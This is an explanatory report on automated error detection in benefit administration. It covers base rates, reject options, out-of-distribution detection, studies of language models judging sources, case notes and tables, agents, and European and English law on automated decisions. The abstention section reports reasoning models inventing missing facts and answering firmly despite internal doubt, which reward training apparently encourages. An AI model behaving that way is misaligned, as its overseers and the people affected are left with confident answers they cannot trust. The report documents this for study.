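| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

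Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged records, or 15 per cent, are wrong. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of the correct records, but there are 99 times as many correct records as wrong ones. It also misses 100 wrong records. These make up about one in 940 of the unflagged records, so an official who checked a few dozen unflagged records would probably find no errors.

If 10 per cent of the records had been wrong, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would have been correct. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same detection rate in both cases. To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, an authority also needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common errors are in its own records.

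### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A program does not have to classify every record as right or wrong. With a *reject option*, it can leave the uncertain ones to a person. Chow worked out the standard rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that an entry is wrong. A mistake costs 1, and sending the case to a person costs *c*, which is less than 0.5. Then:

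- if *p* > 1 − *c*, treat the entry as wrong;
- if *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*, send the case to a person;
- if *p* < *c*, treat the entry as correct.

The rule selects the option with the lowest expected cost, measured relative to the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the probability that an entry is wrong, treating it as wrong has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, treating it as correct costs *p*, and human review always costs *c*. If a mistake costs 500 euros and a review costs 100, *c* is 0.2, and the caseworker receives the cases where *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

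This calculation assumes that the caseworker makes no mistakes. If she gets 10 per cent of the referred cases wrong, each referral costs 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 150 euros, so *c* rises to 0.3 and fewer cases are worth referring. If she gets 40 per cent wrong, *c* is 0.6 and referral is never worthwhile, because guessing the likelier outcome has an expected cost of at most 0.5. The number of cases a program should refer therefore depends on how accurate the caseworkers are.

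The rule also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. An authority that considers a false accusation worse than an overlooked error should require a higher probability before it treats an entry as wrong.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but a real program has to estimate them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Accuracy also trades off against coverage, which is the share of cases that the program handles itself. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a program can be very accurate if it decides almost no cases.

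### Confidence in a wrong input

A predictive score, *P*(*y* | *x*), takes the data *x* as given. If the tax register puts Marta's income at 2,000 euros, a model of benefit eligibility will estimate the probability that someone who earns 2,000 euros is eligible. It may correctly give such a person a very high probability of being ineligible, but Marta actually earns 1,100 euros. A larger error in the register could raise that probability by moving her recorded income further above the limit. Chow's rule would then not refer her case to a caseworker.

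Confidence is also a poor guide when the input is accurate but unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a program to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that similar past cases had different outcomes, or novel, meaning that there were hardly any similar cases. Many common models, including logistic regression and decision trees, learn the boundary between outcomes. Their probabilities can indicate ambiguity, but most such models contain no information about how common an input is.

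*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only to tell cats from dogs. Shown an aeroplane, the model may confidently label it "cat" if the picture happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs. A benefit model could make the same mistake with the first claims from a new kind of household, because it has to assign each claim to one of the outcomes it was trained on.

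Measuring how far a new case lies from the training data is an obvious remedy, but it can miss unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used such a distance to detect pictures of dogs. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the model to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented them with much the same internal numbers. In another test, the researchers trained a detector on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real system would not have. Even this detector could not fully separate the two on difficult image sets. The identical-record problem here arises inside the model, which has discarded a difference that was present in the pictures.

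A case far from the training data can still be answerable. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested models on predicting a mathematical function outside the region where they had seen examples. The function repeats itself, so the training data and this pattern together determined the answer for 56.3 per cent of the distant test points. A detector based on distance abstained on all the points, including those. A group of six models predicted both the determined and the undetermined points badly, and their predictions were too similar to reveal the failure. A benefit claimant aged 102 is much older than most past claimants, but a minimum age of 65 is as easy to apply to him as to anyone else.

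### Detecting a shift

Distribution shift is often easier to detect in a large batch of cases than in a single case. Suppose that 20 per cent of past claimants were self-employed, but 35 per cent of this month's 1,000 claimants are. Chance would typically move the share by only about 1.3 percentage points, so the population has almost certainly changed. The comparison does not show whether the model has become less accurate or which claims it gets wrong. It also cannot detect a new law that changes who is entitled if the same people continue to apply.

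Identifying individual unfamiliar cases is harder, because the developers have examples only of familiar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a program can learn to do this. A program learns in this sense if its average error approaches the lowest error that its type of model allows as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

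*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that no method can, in general, reliably distinguish unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. If the two kinds of case can have the same data, a method cannot always tell them apart, because it must give identical records the same verdict. The paper also proves impossibility results for data that do not overlap. A gap in the training data might be a region where unfamiliar cases occur, or one where familiar cases occur but the sample happened to contain none.

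Fang and colleagues found that, for a standard type of neural network and non-overlapping data, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. An official form with fixed answer options meets that condition, but 20 questions with ten options each allow 10²⁰ different sets of answers, far more than any authority will receive. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

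*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is somewhat more encouraging than earlier work. It allows the number of examples a program needs to vary with the data it faces. Lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases was still not enough for detection, but detection became possible when the two were at least a fixed distance apart, or when they did not overlap and one of their distributions was sufficiently smooth. The first condition may suit photographs of quite different objects, but it suits administrative errors badly, because a wrong file often differs from the right one in a single figure, such as 2,000 instead of 1,100.

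How well a program can recognise unfamiliar data depends on what its developers can assume about familiar data. Suppose that past claimants had incomes between 600 and 2,400 euros. If developers can assume that familiar incomes form one unbroken range, the program can accept any income between those limits and flag the rest, and it will improve as it receives more examples. If familiar incomes could be any set of numbers, the program can be certain only of values it has already seen, so a cautious program would flag a new claimant with 1,101 euros even if earlier claimants had 1,100 and 1,102.

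*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this general problem of learning from examples of one kind only. It identifies the two conditions under which a program can learn when it must choose its final rule from a class fixed in advance, such as all unbroken ranges. The class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class can fit, must be finite. For any set of examples, there must also be a list of rules that fit them, whose length does not depend on the examples, such that only a small share of the list accepts any given doubtful case. The theory assumes that the true rule belongs to the class, which an authority cannot confirm from its familiar examples alone.

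### Where machines do better than officials

Despite these limits, programs are better than officials at routine checking. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) estimates that fraud and error cost British taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023–24. One of the basic tools it mentions checks for duplicate payments to suppliers. A program can compare all of the about 5 billion possible pairs among 100,000 invoices, while an official would have to rely on memory or a sample.

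Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) reports that the latest Scottish exercise detected fraud and error worth an estimated £22 million, or slightly less. This suggests that comparing registers is worthwhile, but people review and investigate the matches, so the full sum cannot be credited to the software alone.

Programs also do arithmetic reliably and apply a rule the same way to the first file of the day and the last, which a caseworker may not do. But a mistaken rule affects every claimant it covers, whereas one caseworker's mistake affects only her own files.

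Finally, a rule-based program can show the caseworker which entries caused a flag. Massoli's framework links each failed requirement to the instruction it came from and to the answers that could resolve it. For the household with the excessive allowance, the output would list the reported allowance and the housing costs, so the caseworker would know which two receipts to ask for. Checking a finished record is fast, but finding the smallest set of changes that would make it consistent can require an impractical amount of computing when many rules interact.

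## How language models judge sources and records

A rule-based program can compare Marta Keller's September pay with the income limit only after someone has entered the figure in a field. A language model can read the payslip itself and her letter explaining that her employer cut her hours in August and that her partner moved out in June. It can therefore run checks that nobody has written as rules. Given the legal rule and the file, it might point out that the tax record covers last year while the rule applies to September, or that the letter contradicts the population register.

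Marta could have written the same letter if her partner still lived in the flat, so reading it does not establish that it is true. Fluent, detailed and calm text can sound credible, but those qualities depend a good deal on education and help with writing. A claimant who writes awkwardly in a second language may be telling the truth, and anyone can have a language model polish a false explanation.

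An authority might want a language model to rate how trustworthy a document's source is, to find a fault in the data, or to decline to answer because something is missing. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at the others. A model may rightly rate employers' payslips as trustworthy but miss that one covers the wrong month.

### Rating news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and human raters judge the reliability of news websites in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. News sites differ greatly from benefit files, but experts have rated thousands of them. The main benchmark was NewsGuard, whose evaluators assess a site's editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

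The researchers took the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. They gave the text to six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model had to label the outlet as reliable or unreliable, place it on the political spectrum and list keywords that explained the verdict. The instructions did not define reliability.

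The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets it rated unreliable. They did less well on the outlets it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini rejected 32 per cent of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. When compared with a second set of expert ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, the models were often more than 90 per cent accurate on outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets as unreliable.

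Nearly half the outlets in the sample were unreliable, so a model that rejects too many sources looks more accurate than it would where unreliable sources are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 letters to a benefit office were unreliable, a model that rejected 32 per cent of the reliable ones would reject 314 reliable letters and catch at most 20 unreliable ones.

Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suspect that this happens because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, rather than because of a partisan preference. The models may therefore reject legitimate right-leaning journalism because it shares some of the extremist vocabulary. They could also wrongly reject honest claimants whose letters happen to resemble dishonest ones.

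### Same verdict, different process

Loru and colleagues argue that the models judge differently from experts even when the two agree. Experts apply explicit standards, while the models seem to rely on word associations and what they absorbed in training. The researchers call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

Their best evidence comes from a test in which the models saw only an outlet's web address. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. A name was evidently enough for most verdicts. But a well-informed person could also rate many newspapers by name, and Gemini's higher score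 with the homepage suggests that it made some use of the page.

The keywords are weaker evidence because a model generates them along with its verdict, and they may not identify what produced that verdict. The keywords for reliable outlets included terms about neutrality and factual reporting, while those for unreliable outlets included "conspiracy" and the names of politicians.

The researchers also had 50 non-experts in Rome follow the same procedure as software agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and judged its reliability. Of the 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, the agents identified all the unreliable ones but also judged many reliable ones unreliable. The people's verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents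 favoured ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it), while the people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

The people relied more on style than the models did and performed worse, which fits poorly with a contrast between human deliberation and machine plausibility. Loru and colleagues suggest that participants who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about the content, but they base this on earlier psychology research and did not observe it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) extends the argument to human and machine judgement in general, and one of the researchers behind it wrote in Scientific American that "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The news experiment does not support such a sharp distinction, at least for people without training.

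How a program judges records matters even when its verdicts match an expert's, because the method affects how it handles cases unlike those it was tested on. Suppose that two programs each match an expert on 95 of 100 past medical letters. One recognises the letterheads of known hospitals. The other checks that the letter names the patient, gives a date and answers the question in the benefit rule. An authority has no reason to prefer either program as long as the same hospitals keep sending the same sorts of letter. But the letterhead program will fail when a new clinic opens, when a claimant copies a letterhead, or when a good hospital sends a letter about the wrong patient.

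The reason for an objection also matters when a claimant appeals. Marta could answer an objection that her son's certificate has no date, but she could do little about one that it does not resemble certificates the authority has accepted before.

An authority can test how a model judges documents without settling whether the model understands anything. It can take a letter and change only one feature. If the verdict changes with the letterhead but not when the date is moved back three years, the model is rating the sender and not checking the date. The authority could test officials in the same way. Where no such test is possible, it could compare verdicts with independently established facts in a new random sample of its own cases. This would give good evidence of accuracy as long as the cases stay similar.

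Marta's tax record comes from a trustworthy source but covers the wrong period, so even a perfect rating of sources would not settle her claim.

### Case notes at a child welfare agency

Case notes are closer to what officials read. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned about staying involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers draw up a service plan with each family that lists activities, such as learning to control anger or taking up treatment, and record their visits, calls and emails in case notes. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could pick out the notes that showed work on a planned activity.

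The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small 2024 model that can run offline, so the confidential notes did not have to go to an outside company. The model received a note and an activity, summarised the note, and answered yes or no. One researcher labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with human label | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes labelled relevant | Relevant notes missed |
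|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the shortest cases, chance alone would produce agreement on about half the notes, so agreement on 80 per cent is about 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By this measure, the model did worse in both groups of longer cases than in either group of shorter ones, though it did worst in the second-longest group rather than the longest.

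In most of the extra errors, the model labelled irrelevant notes as relevant. The rates in the table imply that about a fifth of its "relevant" labels were wrong in the shortest cases and about a third in the longest. A supervisor who relied on those labels could believe that a family was working through its plan when the caseworker was dealing with something else.

The notes were about equally long in all four groups, so note length does not explain the difference. Longer cases more often involved courts, children living away from home and new problems that the plan did not mention. For example, a plan might call for better communication between a parent and a child, but then the parent is placed under house arrest and cannot visit. The later notes deal with the new situation, but the model often counted such notes as progress on the old activity.

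Moon and colleagues traced other errors to particular words. Terms such as "safety plan" and "support system" have specific meanings in child welfare, but the model accepted almost any mention of safety or support. The researchers had removed names to protect the families, and when a plan required the father to do something, the model accepted the same action by anybody. The human reader could often tell from pronouns and context who had acted. The model also missed notes about mental health treatment because it could not connect a hospital's acronym, or a reference to "Form 1", with the planned activity.

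A glossary, the original names or a larger model might well fix some of this. They would not help with one case, where the plan required the agency to engage separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. The agency's staff could see reasons for and against counting those notes as progress. Managers might consider the work outside her duties, while frontline workers know that such help builds trust. Until the agency decides what counts as progress, no model can judge it correctly. One person labelled most of the notes, so the kappa values compare the model with that person's reading. Two trained caseworkers might also have disagreed on some of the notes.

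Even a correct label would describe only what the caseworker wrote. A model can correctly label a note that a father stayed calm during an argument as relevant to his anger management, even if he did not stay calm. Moon and colleagues caution that the notes contain caseworkers' perceptions and may reflect their biases. They consider language models useful for finding notes and themes in a long file, but not for judging a family's progress. They also point out that the model was weakest in the complex cases where workers would most want help.

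### Faults in tables

It is easier to test whether a model has noticed a fault in a table, because numbers leave less room for interpretation. For *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), data experts chose clean tables from fields such as health, education and business and wrote programs that inserted faults into them. The faults were missing values, placeholders such as −1 or 9999, implausible extremes, the same quantity in different formats, and contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ended before it began. Each table came with a question, such as the average fare per mile, and each fault would make the answer wrong unless the model dealt with it.

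The models had instructions to look out for all five types of fault. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for four models from the first half of 2025, all of which could write and run code.

| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Placeholders | Extremes | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
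| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

o4-mini answered every question correctly when the data was clean, so weak arithmetic does not explain its failures on the altered tables. Code helped less with the faults than with the calculations. Gu and colleagues observed that models sometimes ran a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a gap, without identifying what was wrong. o4-mini succeeded in 67.6 per cent of cases when deletion was the right remedy, but in only 44.8 per cent when it had to work out the correct value from other rows or columns. In a benefit file, such a routine might delete an incomplete payslip record that is decisive for the claim.

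A simple validation rule would catch every ride recorded as ending before it begins, but someone has to write the rule first. A language model has the advantage of not needing the rule, but in 2025 it was less consistent. The two methods can be combined by having a model suggest rules, a person check them, and a program apply them to every record.

The scoring was strict because only the exact final answer counted, so a model could spot a fault, handle it badly and score nothing. The test was otherwise easy. Each table contained one type of fault, in at most a tenth of its rows, and the experts had designed every task to have a single right correction. For example, a wrong body mass index can be recalculated from height and weight. But if Marta's payslip shows 1,100 euros and her employer's letter shows 1,400, no calculation will reveal which is right, so the proper response is to ask.

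These scores now belong to the history of the field, and later models may find many more contradictions.

### Answers without evidence

A model can only ask for a missing document if it first refrains from answering without it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and who wants to know how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so a good response points this out instead of supplying a number.

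The researchers assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some questions rested on a false premise, lacked necessary facts, concerned events after the model's training, or had no known answer. Most questions came from existing datasets, but for three of the 20 datasets the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything except the final question. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions to which a model did not give a definite answer.

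Recall ranged from nearly perfect, on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Models that answered more questions correctly did not always abstain better.

Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention. Two models with this training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24 per cent less on average than comparable models without it. They often invented the missing fact and gave a firm answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. A likely cause is that such training rewards correct answers to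 problems that have one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a training stage with such rewards reduced abstention in another family of models.

Another language model scored the responses, and it was right on 88 per cent of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, though not reliably. Like the results of the tests on tables, these figures should not be used as estimates for models released in 2026. But they show that an authority cannot assume a model that answers well also abstains when it should, so it should test both.

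The authority can check for documents it knows it needs without relying on the model. For example, a fixed rule can stop every claim that lacks a payslip for the month in question. The model's restraint matters for gaps that nobody foresaw, such as an earlier assessment that a medical certificate mentions but that is missing from the file.

### Agents that gather evidence

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it search a register, send a message and act on the reply. Unlike a program that reads a finished file, it can get outside evidence, for example by asking a landlord whether Marta's former partner has moved out.

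Asking Marta whether her partner has left is nearly useless for detecting a lie, because she would say yes either way. Suppose a landlord confirms the departure in 90 per cent of cases where the partner has left and 20 per cent of cases where the partner has not. A confirmation multiplies the odds that she is telling the truth by 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. If 70 of every 100 claimants with files like hers are truthful, the odds rise from 7:3 to 31.5:3, which is a probability of about 91 per cent.

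To get a missing fact from a person or record, an agent has to notice the gap, choose a source whose answer would be informative, reach that source, and interpret the answer correctly. If it completes each step in 90 per cent of cases, and the failures are independent, it completes all four in only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of cases. The models in AbstentionBench often failed at the first step, making up the missing fact instead of recognising that they needed to ask for it. An agent can fail at the second step by checking a register's entry against another register that copied it, then treating the agreement as confirmation.

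The news experiment offers a little evidence about agents that collect their own material. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agents of Loru and colleagues downloaded homepages and chose which articles to read. They could assess only 27 of the 37 outlets that the human participants had rated, because some sites blocked them, and they were less accurate than the models in the main test. They also gathered only what each outlet had published, whereas professional fact-checkers typically leave a site to find out what others say about it. An agent that asks a claimant for more of her own documents might obtain the payslip for the right month, but it would have the same weakness.

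An office cannot easily test an unproven agent on real claimants, but it can have another language model play the claimant. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gives reason for caution about this method. In the experiment, people consulted language models about medical scenarios, and the researchers then repeated it with simulated patients. On average the simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right level of care in 57.3 per cent of conversations and identifying relevant conditions in 60.7 per cent. They were also unnaturally uniform, since in 26 of 30 set-ups either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

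More seriously, the simulation barely predicted where real people would struggle. Among GPT-4o users, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about three points higher, and that estimate was uncertain. A simulated Marta would probably answer every question in full, while the real Marta might misunderstand what "household" means, leave a message unanswered for a week or photograph the wrong page.

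### What benchmarks for agents leave out

Organisations usually compare agents before adopting one by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks to see whether any would suit a public authority. They derived six criteria from research on public administration and automation. Tasks should be linked, so that a mistake in one affects the next, as in a real procedure. Tasks should also be realistic and come from the public sector, or at least be subject to its legal demands. The results should include overall performance, cost, and fairness between groups such as men and women or people of different ages.

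No benchmark met all six criteria. The largest gaps were in covering tasks relevant to the public sector and in reporting more than overall performance. The researchers suspect that designers tend to follow computer science conventions and use data they can easily get. Two good partial examples are AgentsCourt, which measures judicial decision-making, and AutoPenBench, which takes an agent through the connected stages of a computer security test, where an early failure affects later stages.

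Linked tasks matter in practice because an agent could score well on deciding from complete files and still be useless in an office where the files arrive incomplete. Rystrøm and colleagues note that past failures, including the Michigan unemployment system, are often blamed on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

A benchmark that fails one of the six criteria can still be useful, and the finding does not show how well agents would perform on a suitable one. The criteria also do not specifically require a test of whether an agent seeks missing evidence. An authority could build such a test from its own settled cases by removing a payslip from some files, replacing it with one for the wrong month in others, and leaving the rest intact. The intact files are needed to identify an agent that asks every claimant for more documents. Such an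 agent would find every gap, but it would also make claimants prove what the authority already knows.

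## Why human judgement is the benchmark, and how accurate it is

A test built from an authority's settled cases measures an agent against officials' decisions. The authority could justify this benchmark by claiming that a person ought to judge the facts of a case like Marta Keller's, or that a person judges them more accurately than a machine. Legal rules and arguments about responsibility bear on the first claim, but only measurement can test the second. Either claim could be true without the other. The law might require officials to decide even if they made more mistakes than the software, and a legislature might assign routine cases to software even if officials made fewer.

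### Inquiry and discretion in English law

English courts reviewing an administrative decision mostly examine how the authority reached it, and do not ask whether they would have decided the same way. Kazim and Tomlinson identify several existing principles that a claimant could use against an official who deferred to a machine. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

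The *duty of inquiry* goes back to a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to end selection by ability. The Lords ruled against the minister. Under the test Lord Diplock set out in that case, which courts still use, a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. For Marta's claim, the right question is what she earned in September. A caseworker who signs a refusal based on last year's tax record, without opening the payslip in the same file, has arguably failed both parts of the test.

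An authority must also consider what the law makes relevant and disregard irrelevant matters. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official could breach this principle by relying on a score alone or out of context. They caution that the duty to consider relevant matters is limited in scope. A mistake about the facts can also make a decision unlawful in some circumstances, as the Court of Appeal accepted in 2004 in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*.

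The rule against *fettering discretion* requires officials who have a choice to actually make it. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who follows a computer's prompt without reflection may be doing much the same. Zerilli and colleagues add in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials may improperly delegate their discretion to the private company that developed the software. The rule applies only where the law leaves a choice. Marta is entitled to the benefit if her household's income was below the limit, so the caseworker has no discretion over that. The caseworker might have discretion over whether to accept a late application.

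Some of these complaints are much easier to prove than others. Marta could point to the payslip and show that the caseworker ignored it, without having to explain why. A claimant who argues that officials have generally come to rely too much on a risk flag needs evidence about many cases, such as figures showing that every flagged claim was refused. Kazim and Tomlinson doubt that authorities always collect such figures in enough detail, or publish them.

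These principles require whoever holds the legal power to decide a case to engage with it, though a program could retrieve the payslip for a caseworker. They do not assume that officials are accurate, as a caseworker can take every reasonable step and still reach the wrong answer.

### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

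Much depends on the word "solely", which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), this was the first time that Article 22 came before the court. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman's creditworthiness, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that only the bank had taken a decision. The court held that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Otherwise neither company might have had to explain the score, because the agency would not have taken a decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated. The case concerned a private contract, but the same reasoning could well cover a benefit office whose officials nearly always sign what the software proposes.

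A year earlier, in case C-817/19, the court had considered the EU's rules on air passenger data. Under these rules, computers compare passengers' booking records with police databases and with criteria that supposedly indicate serious crime. The court accepted the system within limits, including a requirement that a person review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities act on it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read both judgments as linking human intervention to fairness.

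The passenger-data review can also improve accuracy, even if the reviewers are no more accurate overall than the computer. Take the detector from the earlier example, which flagged 5,850 records, only 900 of them correctly. Suppose reviewers clear 80 per cent of the false alarms but also wrongly clear 10 per cent of the real cases. They spare 3,960 people a false accusation and miss 90 real cases, and the share of correct flags rises from 15 to 45 per cent. To do this, the reviewers need evidence that separates real cases from false alarms and that the computer has not already fully used.

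Not every legal system requires a human to make the decision. *Evolving AI-based Automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) describes how Norway is moving towards fully automated decisions, which are expected to bring equal treatment and fewer errors. Norway already automates most tax decisions about individuals, most decisions on housing benefit applications, and more than 70 per cent of those on applications to its student loan fund.

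Galetta and Hofmann think such systems can comply with EU principles of good administration if a sufficiently detailed law defines what the software may do and decisions state their reasons, especially the data behind them. But they call it an illusion that automation removes discretion, because developers have to build an interpretation of the law into the program. Full automation moves that judgement from the caseworker to a developer, who makes it once for everybody. In Marta's case, somebody decided that "income" could mean last year's income divided by twelve.

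Galetta and Hofmann are also wary of arrangements in which a person does sign the decision. Laws on administrative procedure usually concentrate on the investigation, because that is when the authority gathers the facts for its decision. This is also one of the phases in which authorities most often use automation, and the results can determine much of the outcome in advance. Galetta and Hofmann compare such semi-automated decisions to a *trompe-l'œil*, a painting that gives the illusion of depth.

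### Being answerable and being heard

Corrêa and colleagues also discuss two arguments for human oversight that do not depend on accuracy. One is that a person can be held responsible. A person can be deterred by possible consequences and can owe the victim compensation, whereas software has no legal personality and can do neither. This argument requires somebody to be answerable, but not necessarily the official handling the file. The Australian government had to pay compensation for Robodebt even though software had raised many of the debts with hardly any staff involvement. The official's more specific contribution is that, if she has examined a claim, she can explain from her own knowledge why she refused it to anyone who asks.

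A machine's recommendation may weaken that responsibility. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges, who decide whether defendants can go free before trial, received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with judges facing less blame for a mistake when an algorithm has recommended the same decision.

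More public scrutiny does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges who were up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and the rates at which released defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little. A contested election is a crude form of scrutiny, since voters are more likely to hear about a crime by someone on bail than about a person detained needlessly. A duty to give reasons to the person affected might work differently.

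That person also has a claim to be heard. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, obliges EU institutions to hear people before taking a measure that would adversely affect them. Being heard requires more than filling in a form. Robodebt recipients could enter their income on a website, but the software then averaged the annual figure they confirmed. Marta might explain that her former partner still gets his post at the flat because he has no fixed address. A form with a field only for the number of residents can't record this, but a caseworker who hears it can ask where he sleeps.

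Corrêa and colleagues make a related argument about empathy, using the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability or problems at home. In a benefit office, how far empathy can affect a decision depends on the rule being applied. An official cannot lower an income limit out of sympathy, but may be more willing to ask a further question.

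Part of what people want from a human decision-maker may be an explanation. Henning and Langenbach (2024) presented 4,250 participants with three kinds of public decision, made either by a person or automatically. People often consider automated decisions less fair, but giving sufficiently individual reasons for the decision largely closed this gap. The experiment measured how fair a decision seemed, and a wrong decision can also come with persuasive reasons.

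### The broken-leg argument

The best-known reason to expect that people can improve on a formula is what psychologists call the broken-leg argument. Suppose a formula predicts from years of results that a runner will almost certainly start in Saturday's race. A neighbour who knows she broke her leg on Thursday will predict more accurately. The formula does not include broken legs because they were too rare to matter in the past data, but in this case the broken leg outweighs everything else.

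Broken-leg cases also occur in public administration. A caseworker may learn by telephone that Marta's hours fell in August, or notice that the car in a claimant's profile belongs to a man born 20 years before her husband. An official can consider the situation that the entries are supposed to describe and doubt whether they describe it at all.

The argument proves that people can sometimes do better. Whether officials do better overall also depends on how often they think they have found a broken leg when there is none. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and an official overrides 10 of them. If 6 of the overrides correct a mistake and 4 create one, the number of correct decisions rises to 92. If only 3 correct a mistake and 7 create one, it falls to 86. Overriding at random would on average correct 1 mistake and create 9.

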